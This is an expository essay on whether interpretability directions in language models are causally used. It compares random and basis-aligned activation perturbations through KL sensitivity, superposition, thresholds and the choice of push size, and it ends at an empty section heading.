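# Random and basis-aligned perturbations as tests of whether interpretability directions are causally used

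## Directions, bases and the question a perturbation test asks

In a perturbation test, a researcher runs a neural network on some input, changes the numbers that one layer produces, lets the remaining layers run on the changed numbers, and measures how much the output changes. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal numbers stand for, use these tests to check their own descriptions. Suppose they use a method that identifies one pattern of numbers inside a language model as standing for French text. If that is right, adding more of the pattern should make the output more French, and adding an arbitrary pattern of the same size, usually a random one, should not. But learned and random patterns should have different effects for several reasons, and only some of those reasons are evidence that the method works.

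### Activations, directions and dictionaries

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Researchers most often perturb the vector in the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. The number of entries in the vector, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

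An activation vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the model is wide, and a direction is a vector of length one in that space. Reading along a direction v means taking the dot product v·h, which gives the amount of the activation h that lies along v. Pushing along v means adding s·v to h, which moves the activation a distance s along v.

A basis for a d-dimensional space is a set of d directions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, so every activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The raw coordinates are one basis, and any rotation of them is another. Many interpretability methods propose more than d vectors, an overcomplete set that researchers call a dictionary. With a dictionary, each activation can be written as a weighted sum in infinitely many ways, so the method needs another rule to choose among them, usually that the sum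 should use few vectors. "Learned basis" is a loose term for whatever set of directions a method proposes as the model's units, including dictionaries.

The usual reason to expect more units than dimensions is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions at nearly right angles. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. This causes little trouble for rare features, which are seldom active at the same time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present,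 the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. The evidence for superposition in large language models is weaker. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, call it indirect and cite the success of sparse autoencoders as the main evidence.

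A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that reconstructs an activation vector through one hidden layer, usually wider than the vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trains the SAE to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the hidden values, which keeps most of them at zero. Each hidden unit contributes one dictionary vector. A contrastive direction requires no training. It is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of sentences, paired so that the sentences in each pair differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a sample of activations varies most, in order of variance.

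None of these three methods uses information about what later layers do with the activation. An SAE can reconstruct activations very well from vectors that the rest of the network never treats as separate, and nothing in its training would show this.

### When the axes themselves are special

Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis privileged when the architecture makes its directions special, so it is worth examining before anyone has learned a basis. The standard case is a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, as the inner layers of a transformer's MLP blocks do. Rotating those activations changes the quantities the function acts on. This encourages features to line up with single coordinates, called neurons here, though they often don't.

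The residual stream has no such function. If we rotated it and made matching adjustments to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave identically. By this argument, coordinate 17 of the stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) showed that the residual stream of a trained transformer can have a privileged basis. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. The researchers also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features lay along random directions, the coordinates of an activation should have a kurtosis of 3, the same as a bell curve. The measured values were far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Yet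 rotating the model's weights hardly changed its error. The researchers suspected that the privileged basis came from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a small language model that was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and showed no privileged basis in its stream.

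So a set of directions can stand out sharply in the activation statistics even if the model would compute just as well in any other set.

### Reading, pushing and using

People often confuse three claims about a direction. The weakest is that v·h is high when a concept is present and low when it is absent, so one can read the concept off the direction. The second is that pushing along the direction changes the output. If the output changes in the way the direction's description implies, the direction is causally used. The strongest is that the model uses the direction as a unit. This means that, without any intervention, the model carries the concept as an amount along this direction, and later layers respond to that amount rather than to amounts along other, overlapping directions.

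Philosophers of representation have long separated the first claim from the other two. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's 2023 criteria as requiring both that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information for its task.

Experiments also separate what can be read from an activation from what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe, a linear classifier that reads off an activation whether the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is dealing with a true statement. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to it. The top hundred features on each list had twelve in common. They then removed features from the activation and counted changed answers. Removing features on both lists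 flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. The gap was smaller when the team ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, with figures of 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% in the same order. These results suggest that the model uses the features this probe weights heavily, but less than their weights imply.

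A direction can also be good for reading a concept but less good for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions between the contrastive direction and a classifier that corrects for the spread of activations within each class. The classifier tilts away from noisy directions to cancel the noise, which helps reading but has no comparable benefit for steering. They tested three models on truthfulness and sentiment, and the best direction for steering was closer to the contrastive direction than the best one for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

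The difference between the second claim and the third is harder to see, but a network small enough to work through by hand helps. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first hidden value doesn't affect the output, the second is always zero, and the third passes x to the output.

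The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third value. Reading works, since v·h = x/√2. To test pushing, we run the network on x = 1 and replace the amount along v with the amount it would have for x = 5, an operation called patching. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. In normal running, the signal goes through the third value, so anyone who ran only these two checks would correctly report that v encodes x but wrongly report that the network uses it. The amount along v normally varies with x only because the first value does, and the first value doesn't affect the output. Patching that amount also changes the second value, which does affect the output but is normally zero.

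Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that there is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues detect bad directions by removing the part of a direction that the next weights erase and checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the "honest" direction (0, 0, 1). The trimmed vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the honest direction fails. But it fails only because the trimmed vector is shorter than the original. If the trimmed vector is rescaled to length one, the output is 5, and the same is true for the trimmed version of v. The test can't distinguish the two directions in a network this small, because with a single output number both trim down to a multiple of (0, 2, 1).

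Their other point, that linear algebra has no preferred basis, still holds. Makelov and colleagues grant in a footnote that one can rotate the hidden layer so that v becomes an axis and takes the role of the direction the network actually uses. Patching the third value alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. The third claim is therefore meaningful only where something determines what the parts are, such as a nonlinearity or the division of a real model into components.

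GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has such parts. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands some milk to somebody. The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Makelov and colleagues searched one MLP layer for the direction whose patch would best swap the names, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Patching the whole layer removed none of it (−8%). Patching the single direction removed 46.7%, but only 13.5% after trimming. Patching a direction they found in the residual stream removed 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference, and still removed 127.5% after trimming. Wu and colleagues object that the MLP patch flipped just 4.2% of the model's answers, which they read as a failure to find any structure. On either reading, the MLP direction is not the model's unit for name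 position, yet it would have passed a test that required only some effect on the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim similarly caution that getting sensible text by pushing along one of their own contrastive directions does not establish that the direction is a feature of the model.

### Where the comparison with random directions began

The practice of comparing learned or natural units with random ones goes back to image classifiers. Researchers used to interpret a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions in the layer's activation space, judging the images by eye. In a network for handwritten digits, one neuron responded most strongly to digits with a rounded lower stroke, and one random direction to digits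 with a loop at the lower left. They found the same in AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, and concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual neurons.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a count of the concepts a layer detects. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, covering scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the labelled regions for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. A neuron scoring above 0.04 counted as a detector for that concept, and the layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector. If interpretable directions were everywhere, as Szegedy and colleagues thought, a random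 rotation of the layer should change which concepts were detected but not how many. When Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle.

The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the study, by retraining the layers above. Accuracy was 51.7% on rotated activations and 51.9% on unrotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and interpretability dropped in both.

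Part of the disagreement with the 2013 result is probably because judging a direction by its top images is a lenient test. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top images make it look like a consistent head detector, but whose overlap score across the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single neuron. The few images at the extreme end of almost any direction may well resemble one another. The count is also biased, because it omits directions that track something outside the 1,197 concepts. AlexNet's neurons also form a privileged basis, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the coordinates of a residual stream.

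Cunningham and colleagues extended the comparison to SAE dictionaries. They had a language model describe what activates each direction and then use the description to predict the direction's activations on new text, and they scored how well the predictions matched the real activations. In early layers of a small model, SAE vectors scored clearly higher than random directions, raw coordinates and principal components, but their advantage was minimal in the last layer.

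All of these comparisons concern the first claim, about what activates a direction. Szegedy and colleagues never changed an activation, and the rotated AlexNet computes the same function as the original, so neither study could have shown whether the network depends on one set of directions more than another. Cunningham and colleagues did edit activations along their SAE vectors, but they compared these edits only with edits using principal components and a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty, not with edits along random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since studied an interventional form of the old question about neurons and their combinations by perturbing activations along mixtures of learned vectors.

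## What a random push and a basis-aligned push can each show

For small pushes to an activation, the average change in output over a complete basis equals the average over random directions, whatever the basis is. If pushes along the vectors of a learned basis still change the output more on average than random pushes, then either the vectors are concentrated in a sensitive part of the space, someone selected the strong ones, or the pushes were too large for the small-push rule to hold. Only the last case is likely to mean that the model treats the vectors as units.

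### Small pushes and the sensitivity matrix

The usual measure of the output change is the KL divergence. If p are the model's next-token probabilities before the push and q the probabilities after it, KL is the average of log(p/q), weighting each token by p. It is zero when the push changes nothing and positive otherwise. The unpushed activation is therefore at a minimum of KL, where the slope is zero, and the effect of a small push grows with the square of its length. For a push of length s along direction v,

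KL ≈ (s²/2) · vᵀFv.

The sensitivity matrix F has one row and one column per dimension of the activation, and it differs between layers and inputs. Below, "the effect of v" means vᵀFv.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the formula in two steps. The later layers turn the activation into logits, one score per token, and a small push changes the logits by about s·Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities p, and for a small change Δz in the logits, KL is about ½Δzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δz. Combining the steps gives F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

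Δzᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δz is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If two tokens each have 50% probability, a push that raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1 produces a variance of 0.01 and a KL of about 0.005. A push that raises both by 0.1 produces zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on differences between logits.

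F is the exact matrix of second derivatives of KL at the unpushed activation, even though it contains only first derivatives of the network. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the curvature of the later layers adds nothing there, because its term is multiplied by the slope of KL, which is zero at that point. According to *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), the remaining error shrinks with the cube of the push length, as long as the later layers are three times differentiable.

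Under the formula, doubling a push should quadruple the KL, and pushing along −v should give the same KL as pushing along v. Both are easy to check on a real model. If either fails, the push is too large for the formula.

### Why a complete basis ties with random directions

In coordinates, vᵀFv is the sum of F_ij · v_i · v_j over all i and j. If v is an isotropic random direction in d dimensions, the products v_i · v_j with i ≠ j average to zero, because flipping the sign of one entry of v gives an equally likely direction. The squares v_i² have equal averages and sum to one, so each averages 1/d. The average effect is therefore the sum of F's diagonal entries divided by d, or trace(F)/d.

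Now take any orthonormal basis b₁, …, b_d, meaning d perpendicular unit vectors. The effect of b_i equals trace(F · b_i b_iᵀ), and the matrices b_i b_iᵀ add up to the identity. The d effects therefore sum to trace(F), and their average is again trace(F)/d.

The same argument applies to a dictionary of m unit vectors g₁, …, g_m if the matrices g_i g_iᵀ sum to m/d times the identity. This condition is the exact meaning of "evenly spread", and a set that meets it is a tight frame. An orthonormal basis is the case m = d.

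The tie holds on each input separately, so it also holds on average over many inputs. It doesn't depend on whether the vectors are features, so it would hold for a basis of principal components, raw coordinates or randomly generated vectors.

In a two-dimensional example, rotating the axes changes their individual effects but not the average. Let F = diag(9, 1), so pushing the model along the first axis has an effect of 9 and pushing it along the second has an effect of 1. If the axes are rotated by 30 degrees, the effects are 7 and 3, and if they are rotated by 45 degrees, both are 5. The average is 5 in each case, which is also the average effect of random directions.

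Trained dictionaries are rarely evenly spread. For tiny pushes, the average effect of a dictionary is trace(FM), where M is the average of the matrices g_i g_iᵀ and describes how the vectors are spread across the space. A trained dictionary can therefore have a larger average effect than isotropic directions even when the pushes are tiny. But any other set of unit vectors with the same M has the same average effect, even if none of those vectors corresponds to anything. The average effect of tiny pushes therefore can't show whether the individual vectors are the right ones, only where they lie as a group.

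### The most uneven basis

The average effect is the same for every orthonormal basis, but the spread around it varies, so the spread is one possible way to score a basis. If a model computes with only a few features on each input, a good basis should contain a few vectors with strong effects and many with almost none.

Unfortunately, we know in advance that the eigenvectors of F do best on such a score. These are the perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_d that F stretches without turning, and the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the amounts of stretching. The effect of any direction b is the sum of λ_j · (b·u_j)². The weights (b·u_j)² sum to one, so each effect is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and averaging reduces the differences between effects. Across a whole basis, the eigenvectors therefore have the most uneven effects possible. The top eigenvector has the largest effect of any direction,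 the top two have the largest total effect of any two perpendicular directions, and so on. In the example above, the axes are the eigenvectors.

A score that is higher when a few directions have strong effects and many have weak ones would therefore rank the eigenvectors of F highest in every network, including an untrained one with random weights.

When features overlap, the eigenvectors are generally not the features. Suppose a model has two equally important features, f₁ and f₂, at an angle of 60 degrees, and F = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ. Each feature has an effect of 1.25, because a push along one also moves the reading of the other. The eigenvectors are the direction halfway between the features, with an effect of 1.5, and the direction of their difference, with 0.5. Someone searching for the most sensitive direction would find the blend and miss both features. (The features average 1.25 while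 trace(F)/2 is 1. They beat isotropic directions because they lean the same way and so aren't evenly spread.)

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim generalize this. A quadratic response has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so it can't privilege more features than there are dimensions, as superposition would require. Even with d or fewer features, it can't be more sensitive to every feature than to every non-feature direction. If the eigenvalues differ, some mixtures of strong features have larger effects than the weakest feature. In the example, the 45-degree direction has an effect of 5, while the weakest feature has an effect of 1. If the eigenvalues are all equal, every direction has the same effect.

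In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed F exactly for GPT-2 Small to find steering directions that disturb the rest of the output as little as possible. They proved that trace(F)/d is the best single number to stand in for F, but its error exceeded 97% of the size of F at all four layers they studied. They measured how uneven F is with the participation rank, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. This equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and positive and the rest are zero. The values were between about 6 and 34, in a model with 768 dimensions.

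A learned vector needs only slight alignment with the sensitive directions to stand out from a set of random ones. The effects of isotropic random directions stay close to the average, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter to a bit over half of it. The top eigenvector's effect exceeds the average by a factor of at least d divided by the participation rank, which is over 20 at the flatter end and about 130 at the uneven end. A vector there with an alignment of 0.3 to the top eigenvector has at least eleven times the average effect, even if the rest of it is arbitrary.

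The choice of summary statistic can also change the conclusion. On average, pushes along eigenvectors have about as large an effect as pushes along random directions. But most eigenvectors have almost no effect, so they look much worse if we instead count how many have a larger effect than a typical random direction.

Some of this unevenness may come from the choice of text. In the steering experiments, Wang and colleagues kept only positions where the three most likely next tokens were verb forms with a combined probability of at least 70%. These positions have few plausible next tokens, so there are few ways to change the prediction, and F may well be flatter on ordinary text.

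Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried using a basis of this kind for interpretability in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They dropped directions in which a layer's activations hardly varied and rescaled the rest to have equal variance. They then rotated the result onto the directions with the strongest effects on the next layer, using derivatives pooled over many inputs. These directions are the eigenvectors of a matrix much like F, with the next layer's activations in place of the output. In a small transformer trained on modular addition and in an image classifier, this basis isolated more of the directions that mattered for the computation than PCA did. In the language models GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-1M, its features were no more interpretable than principal components. A version that used effects on the final layer gave similar results.

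This doesn't prove that sensitive directions are never features, since a model could use units that people find hard to interpret. The method also assumes at most as many features as dimensions, so superposition alone would make it fail. But the result does fit the algebra, which allows us to rank directions by their downstream effect without learning what they mean.

### A win that comes from variance

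Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and so a learned basis can beat isotropic directions without having found anything.

Imagine a layer with 100 dimensions. Ten are busy: the activation has a variance of 10 along each, and the model's sensitivity along each is also 10. The other 90 are quiet, with a variance of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.1. Isotropic directions spread themselves evenly over all 100 dimensions and have an average effect of (10·10 + 90·0.1)/100 = 1.09. Covariance-matched directions, which favour dimensions in proportion to their variance, average (10·10·10 + 90·0.1·0.1)/(10·10 + 90·0.1), or about 9.2. (If we scale each draw to length one before averaging, the figure is closer to 9.0.)

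| Directions | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | 1.09 |
| Any orthonormal basis of all 100 dimensions | 1.09 |
| Covariance-matched random | about 9.2 |
| Any orthonormal basis of the ten busy dimensions | 10 |

Any basis of the busy subspace beats isotropic noise by a factor of nine. But sensitivity is 10 in every direction within that subspace, so a random rotation of the ten axes would score the same. The test has detected only that the method put its vectors where activations vary. PCA does this by construction. SAEs should tend to do it too, because most of the squared error they minimise comes from the busy dimensions. Against covariance-matched directions, the ninefold advantage shrinks to about 10%.

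The example assumes that the model is most sensitive where activations vary most. This is plausible, because training puts little pressure on later layers to respond to dimensions that barely change, but it is not guaranteed. If the two sensitivities were swapped, isotropic directions would average 9.01, while any basis of the high-variance subspace would get 0.1. The basis would then score about ninety times lower than isotropic directions, which would be just as uninformative about the basis as the original result. A layer might behave like this if some of its high-variance directions carry large, constantly shifting values that later layers mostly normalise away.

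### When later layers have thresholds

The equal-average result depends on the response being a sum of squares. Suppose instead that there are d perpendicular features and the response to a push is the sum of the fourth powers of its readings on them. A unit push along a feature produces a response of 1, while a random unit push averages 3/(d + 2), or about 0.004 in 768 dimensions. If the response is the sum of the absolute readings, the feature push still produces 1, but the random push averages about 22. So pushes along the true features can have much larger or much smaller effects than random ones, depending on the exponent applied to the readings. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a test on this by estimating the exponent from real models.

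Interpretability researchers have reason to expect a model to respond more strongly to a push along a feature than to a random push of the same length. If later layers treat a feature's value as zero whenever it falls below some threshold, a push along an inactive feature adds its full length to that feature's value. A random push is spread over thousands of features and may not lift any of them over the threshold.

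We can estimate the difference. In d dimensions, the alignment between a random direction and a fixed feature is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 768, that is 0.036. The chance that one alignment exceeds t is roughly exp(−t²d/2), so among m features, the largest should be near the value of t at which m·exp(−t²d/2) equals one:

largest chance alignment ≈ √(2 ln m / d).

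With m = 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension, this gives 0.16, so a random push must be about six times as long as a push along a feature before it lifts even one feature over the threshold. The formula slightly overestimates at this size, and the true factor is closer to seven. The estimate also assumes that the features start near zero, but interference from features that are already active would bring some of them closer to the threshold.

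Thresholds matter here because they respond to how concentrated the readings are. In an evenly spread dictionary, the squared readings of any unit push, random or along a feature, sum to m/d, which is 32 in this case. A quadratic response that weights all the features equally depends only on this sum, so it is the same for both pushes. A threshold response can differ, because the feature push produces one reading of 1, while the random push's largest reading is around 0.16.

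F can therefore miss such a feature completely. Below an exact threshold, a tiny push along an inactive feature changes nothing, so the feature contributes nothing to F. The eigenvectors of F can point only to what the model already responds to on that input. Finding inactive features requires pushes too large for the formula that defines F.

### Why computing in superposition would need thresholds

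The case for thresholds is theoretical. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how a network could compute with more features than it has dimensions, rather than just store them. Their features are either on or off, and only a few are on at once. The basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is on exactly when both features are on. They showed that one layer can do this with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, but each reading has a small error around 0 or 1 because the overlapping features interfere.

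The errors from a single approximate layer are harmless, but they can grow exponentially with depth if its outputs feed another such layer. If an error starts at 0.02 and doubles at each layer, it reaches 0.64 after five layers, and a feature that is off looks closer to on than off. No linear operation can remove these errors, because when there are more features than dimensions, a linear map that reads every feature out of the activation has too low a rank to recover each one without interference from the others.

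Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correcting layer after every computing layer. It reads each feature and, if the feature is on, writes +1 or −1 into a random set of neurons. Each neuron then applies a staircase function that rounds its value to the nearest whole number if that number is less than 1/3 away. This removes small errors before the next computing layer. They proved that networks with these added layers can run very deep sparse circuits while using fewer neurons per layer than the circuit has features.

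They also suggest a simpler noise filter for use in SAEs, which sets readings below a cutoff to zero and passes larger ones unchanged. The staircase is flat around 1 as well as around 0, so small pushes along a feature that is already on would also have no effect, whereas the noise filter would let them through. If real models work more like the noise filter, random pushes should act mainly through the features active on the current input, and comparisons should analyze active and inactive features separately.

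Probing a model without perturbing it doesn't show which features it uses. A wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs readable by a linear probe, even though later computation doesn't use most of these ANDs. Hänni and colleagues therefore urge caution about how many SAE features a model really uses.

These constructions differ greatly from a trained language model. The proofs concern binary, sparse features in the limit of very large networks, and they show that such networks can work with error correction, not that training produces it. The researchers acknowledge that their whole picture could be "thoroughly confused". One of them, Jake Mendel, had worked with Stefan Heimersheim on measurements of GPT-2 that found plateaus around its activations, within which small pushes hardly change the output. According to the paper, these plateaus are only weak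 evidence for an error-correcting mechanism.

### A prediction of spikes

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions changed a model's predictions more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. One reader commented that this might be a good sign for SAEs, drawing on a joint post about computation in superposition. The post was apparently *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, part of which grew into the paper by Hänni and colleagues.

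The comment applies the threshold argument to SAE errors. A small random push is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so it changes each reading only a little, and the error correction removes the changes. A push of the same length along a few features concentrates the change and can set off different computation. If this is right, KL plotted over a small sphere around the true activation should spike in the feature directions. An SAE that learned the right directions but got the amounts slightly wrong would make errors in those directions.

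The commenter was unsure of this explanation, having thought about it for less than ten minutes, and suggested another test. It would change how strongly features are active in an SAE's reconstruction, keep the same number of features active, and compare the effect with that of a random change of equal length. Gurnee replied that the true explanation was probably more complicated. If the commenter were right, SAE errors should always be far out in the tail of the distribution for random errors, but in Gurnee's data some reconstructions were about as harmful as random points and others were much worse.

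Another reader suggested an explanation without spikes. As in the variance example, SAE errors might lie in directions where changes matter, while most of a random push's length lies in directions that the model discards. Both accounts predict that SAE errors do more damage than isotropic noise, so the finding doesn't support one over the other.

### What follows for a test

A random push measures general robustness. For small pushes, the average effect over isotropic directions estimates trace(F)/d, and for larger ones, it shows how much unstructured noise a layer can absorb. This average is useful for comparing layers, models or inputs and as a scale for judging other pushes, but it contains no information about any particular basis.

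A basis-aligned push can identify a direction that specifically affects the model's output, but only if the comparison directions have the same share of the active, sensitive dimensions and the researcher has not chosen the vectors by their effects. With spectra like those measured in GPT-2 Small, the strongest of 24,576 isotropic random directions would have roughly two to five times the average effect. A researcher who tests a whole dictionary and compares its top vector with the random average would therefore see an advantage even if the dictionary contained only random directions. Measuring the chosen vector again on new inputs removes only the part of this advantage that comes from measurement error. If the vector lies near a top eigenvector of F on most inputs, it will still have a large effect, so the random directions need to go through the same selection.

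Even if a push along the direction produces a higher KL than the baseline pushes in a fair comparison, this shows only that the direction has a strong effect. KL doesn't distinguish between kinds of change in the prediction, so a push along a supposed French direction could score as high by turning the output into random punctuation as by turning it into French.

The size of the push helps to separate the explanations. An advantage from variance or from the eigenvectors of F appears even for the smallest pushes, and the ratio between learned and random effects stays constant as long as the quadratic formula holds. An advantage from thresholds appears only once the learned push is long enough to cross one, and it should disappear for very long pushes. For example, if there are 768 perpendicular features and each switches on when its reading passes 0.5, a push of length 1 along one feature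 switches on that feature, while a random push of length 1 switches on none. At a length of about 4.6, the random push switches on one feature on average. At a length of 100, it switches on around 340, while the feature push still switches on just one.

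## Setting the size, place and readout of the perturbation

Besides the size of a perturbation, researchers have to choose how to change the activation, which layer and tokens to change it at, and what to measure afterwards. Some of these choices change what a comparison tests, as well as its result.

### Adding, rotating, removing and doubling

The simplest operation adds s·v to the activation h, which changes both the length and direction of h. In most transformers, each attention or MLP block first rescales its input to a standard length, so adding a long vector also shrinks the rest of that input.

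Rotation keeps the length fixed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the part of the direction that is perpendicular to h, scale it to length one (call the result u), and turn h towards it by an angle α:

h(α) = cos(α) · h + sin(α) · |h| · u.

Rotating an activation h by an angle α moves it a distance of 2|h| · sin(α/2). It also scales the original activation by cos(α), so at 40 degrees only 77% of its strength remains. This loss is the same for every direction at a given angle, so it doesn't favour any of them, but an effect may come from the loss rather than from the added direction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) uses rotation because, under very long straight pushes, some models' layers did little more than add a constant vector to the activation.

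Removing a direction subtracts the amount present, giving h − (v·h)v. For an SAE feature, the researcher subtracts the feature's value times its dictionary vector. Doubling adds the same amount. The two operations move the activation equally far in opposite directions, so the small-push formula predicts the same KL for both. If removing a feature has a large effect and doubling it has none, the push is too large for the formula, perhaps because the feature was already well above a threshold.

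Removing a feature tests whether the current output depends on it, so this works only on inputs where the feature is active. Adding a feature tests whether later layers would respond to it. Suppose a model carries the same information along two directions, and later layers use whichever reading is larger. Removing either direction alone changes nothing, but adding enough of either changes the output. A researcher who only removed directions one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

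Removing a direction by setting v·h to zero can produce a value that no input does. If v·h is always between 4 and 6, for example, replacing it with its mean of 5 is a gentler test. Removal can also change the output when the model doesn't normally use the direction. In the three-value network of Makelov and colleagues, removing v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0.

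### How far to push

The easiest choice is to give every perturbation the same length or the same angle. Natural activations get longer from layer to layer, so a perturbation's length means little unless it is stated as a fraction of the activation's length, |h|.

A second option is to use the direction's own scale. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales its vector so that one unit equals the gap between the averages of two classes of examples. If the positive examples average 7 along v and the negative ones 3, one unit is a push of length 4. This keeps the push close in size to changes that the model makes itself. But a random direction has no classes to define a unit, so its push has to be given the learned direction's length. If two learned directions have different gaps, their effects differ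 partly because one push is longer.

The third option is to match the KL. By the small-push formula, where F is the sensitivity matrix, a push along v reaches a chosen KL, written κ, at the length

s = √(2κ / vᵀFv).

If two directions have vᵀFv equal to 9 and 1, pushes of equal length produce nine times as much KL along the first as along the second. The second push must be three times as long as the first to produce the same KL. For κ = 0.1, the lengths are about 0.15 and 0.45.

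Comparing directions at equal KL is right for a claim about what a direction does. If pushing along a supposed French direction makes text more French, we want to know whether other directions would do the same with an equal overall disturbance. Suppose the supposed French direction raises a Frenchness score by 2 per unit of length and another direction raises it by 1, so the first has twice the effect at equal length. The second could still raise the score 1.5 times as much as the first at equal KL, if more of the first direction's KL comes from changes other than Frenchness.

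Matching pushes by KL is the wrong comparison for a claim that the model is sensitive to a direction, because every matched push has the same KL by construction. The ninefold difference then shows up only in the lengths needed to reach that KL, so those lengths are worth reporting.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a procedure for auditing steering vectors, matches KL on neutral prompts that don't overlap with the behavioural test. Each direction's size is adjusted by trial until its average KL over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11. The search never uses the behaviour score, since otherwise a researcher could tune the learned direction to do well and leave the random ones untuned. In twelve fits, KL grew roughly with the square of the size, but the behavioural effect per unit of √KL changed with size, so we can't infer from a match at a KL of 0.1 what would happen at 0.5. A match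 on neutral text also doesn't guarantee a match on the test prompts, where F may be different.

Matching KL can also require much longer random pushes. Even a slight alignment with the top eigenvector of F can give a learned direction eleven times the average effect. A typical random push must then be more than three times as long as the learned one to reach the same KL.

Wang and colleagues instead adjust the size of each push until the target concept (a verb form, such as "runs" rather than "run") reaches a set probability, then compare the KL over all the other tokens. In the median case in GPT-2 Small, ordinary contrastive directions disturbed the other tokens 1.4 times as much as directions computed from F. This method suits someone who wants to steer a model with little effect on other tokens, but a random direction may never reach the target probability.

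A single perturbation size may not suit every input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering is unreliable partly because the perturbation must be large enough to overcome what the model would otherwise have predicted but small enough not to break its computation, and both limits may vary between inputs. Measuring the effect at a range of sizes takes more compute, but the comparison then doesn't depend on one size.

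### Where to push and what to measure

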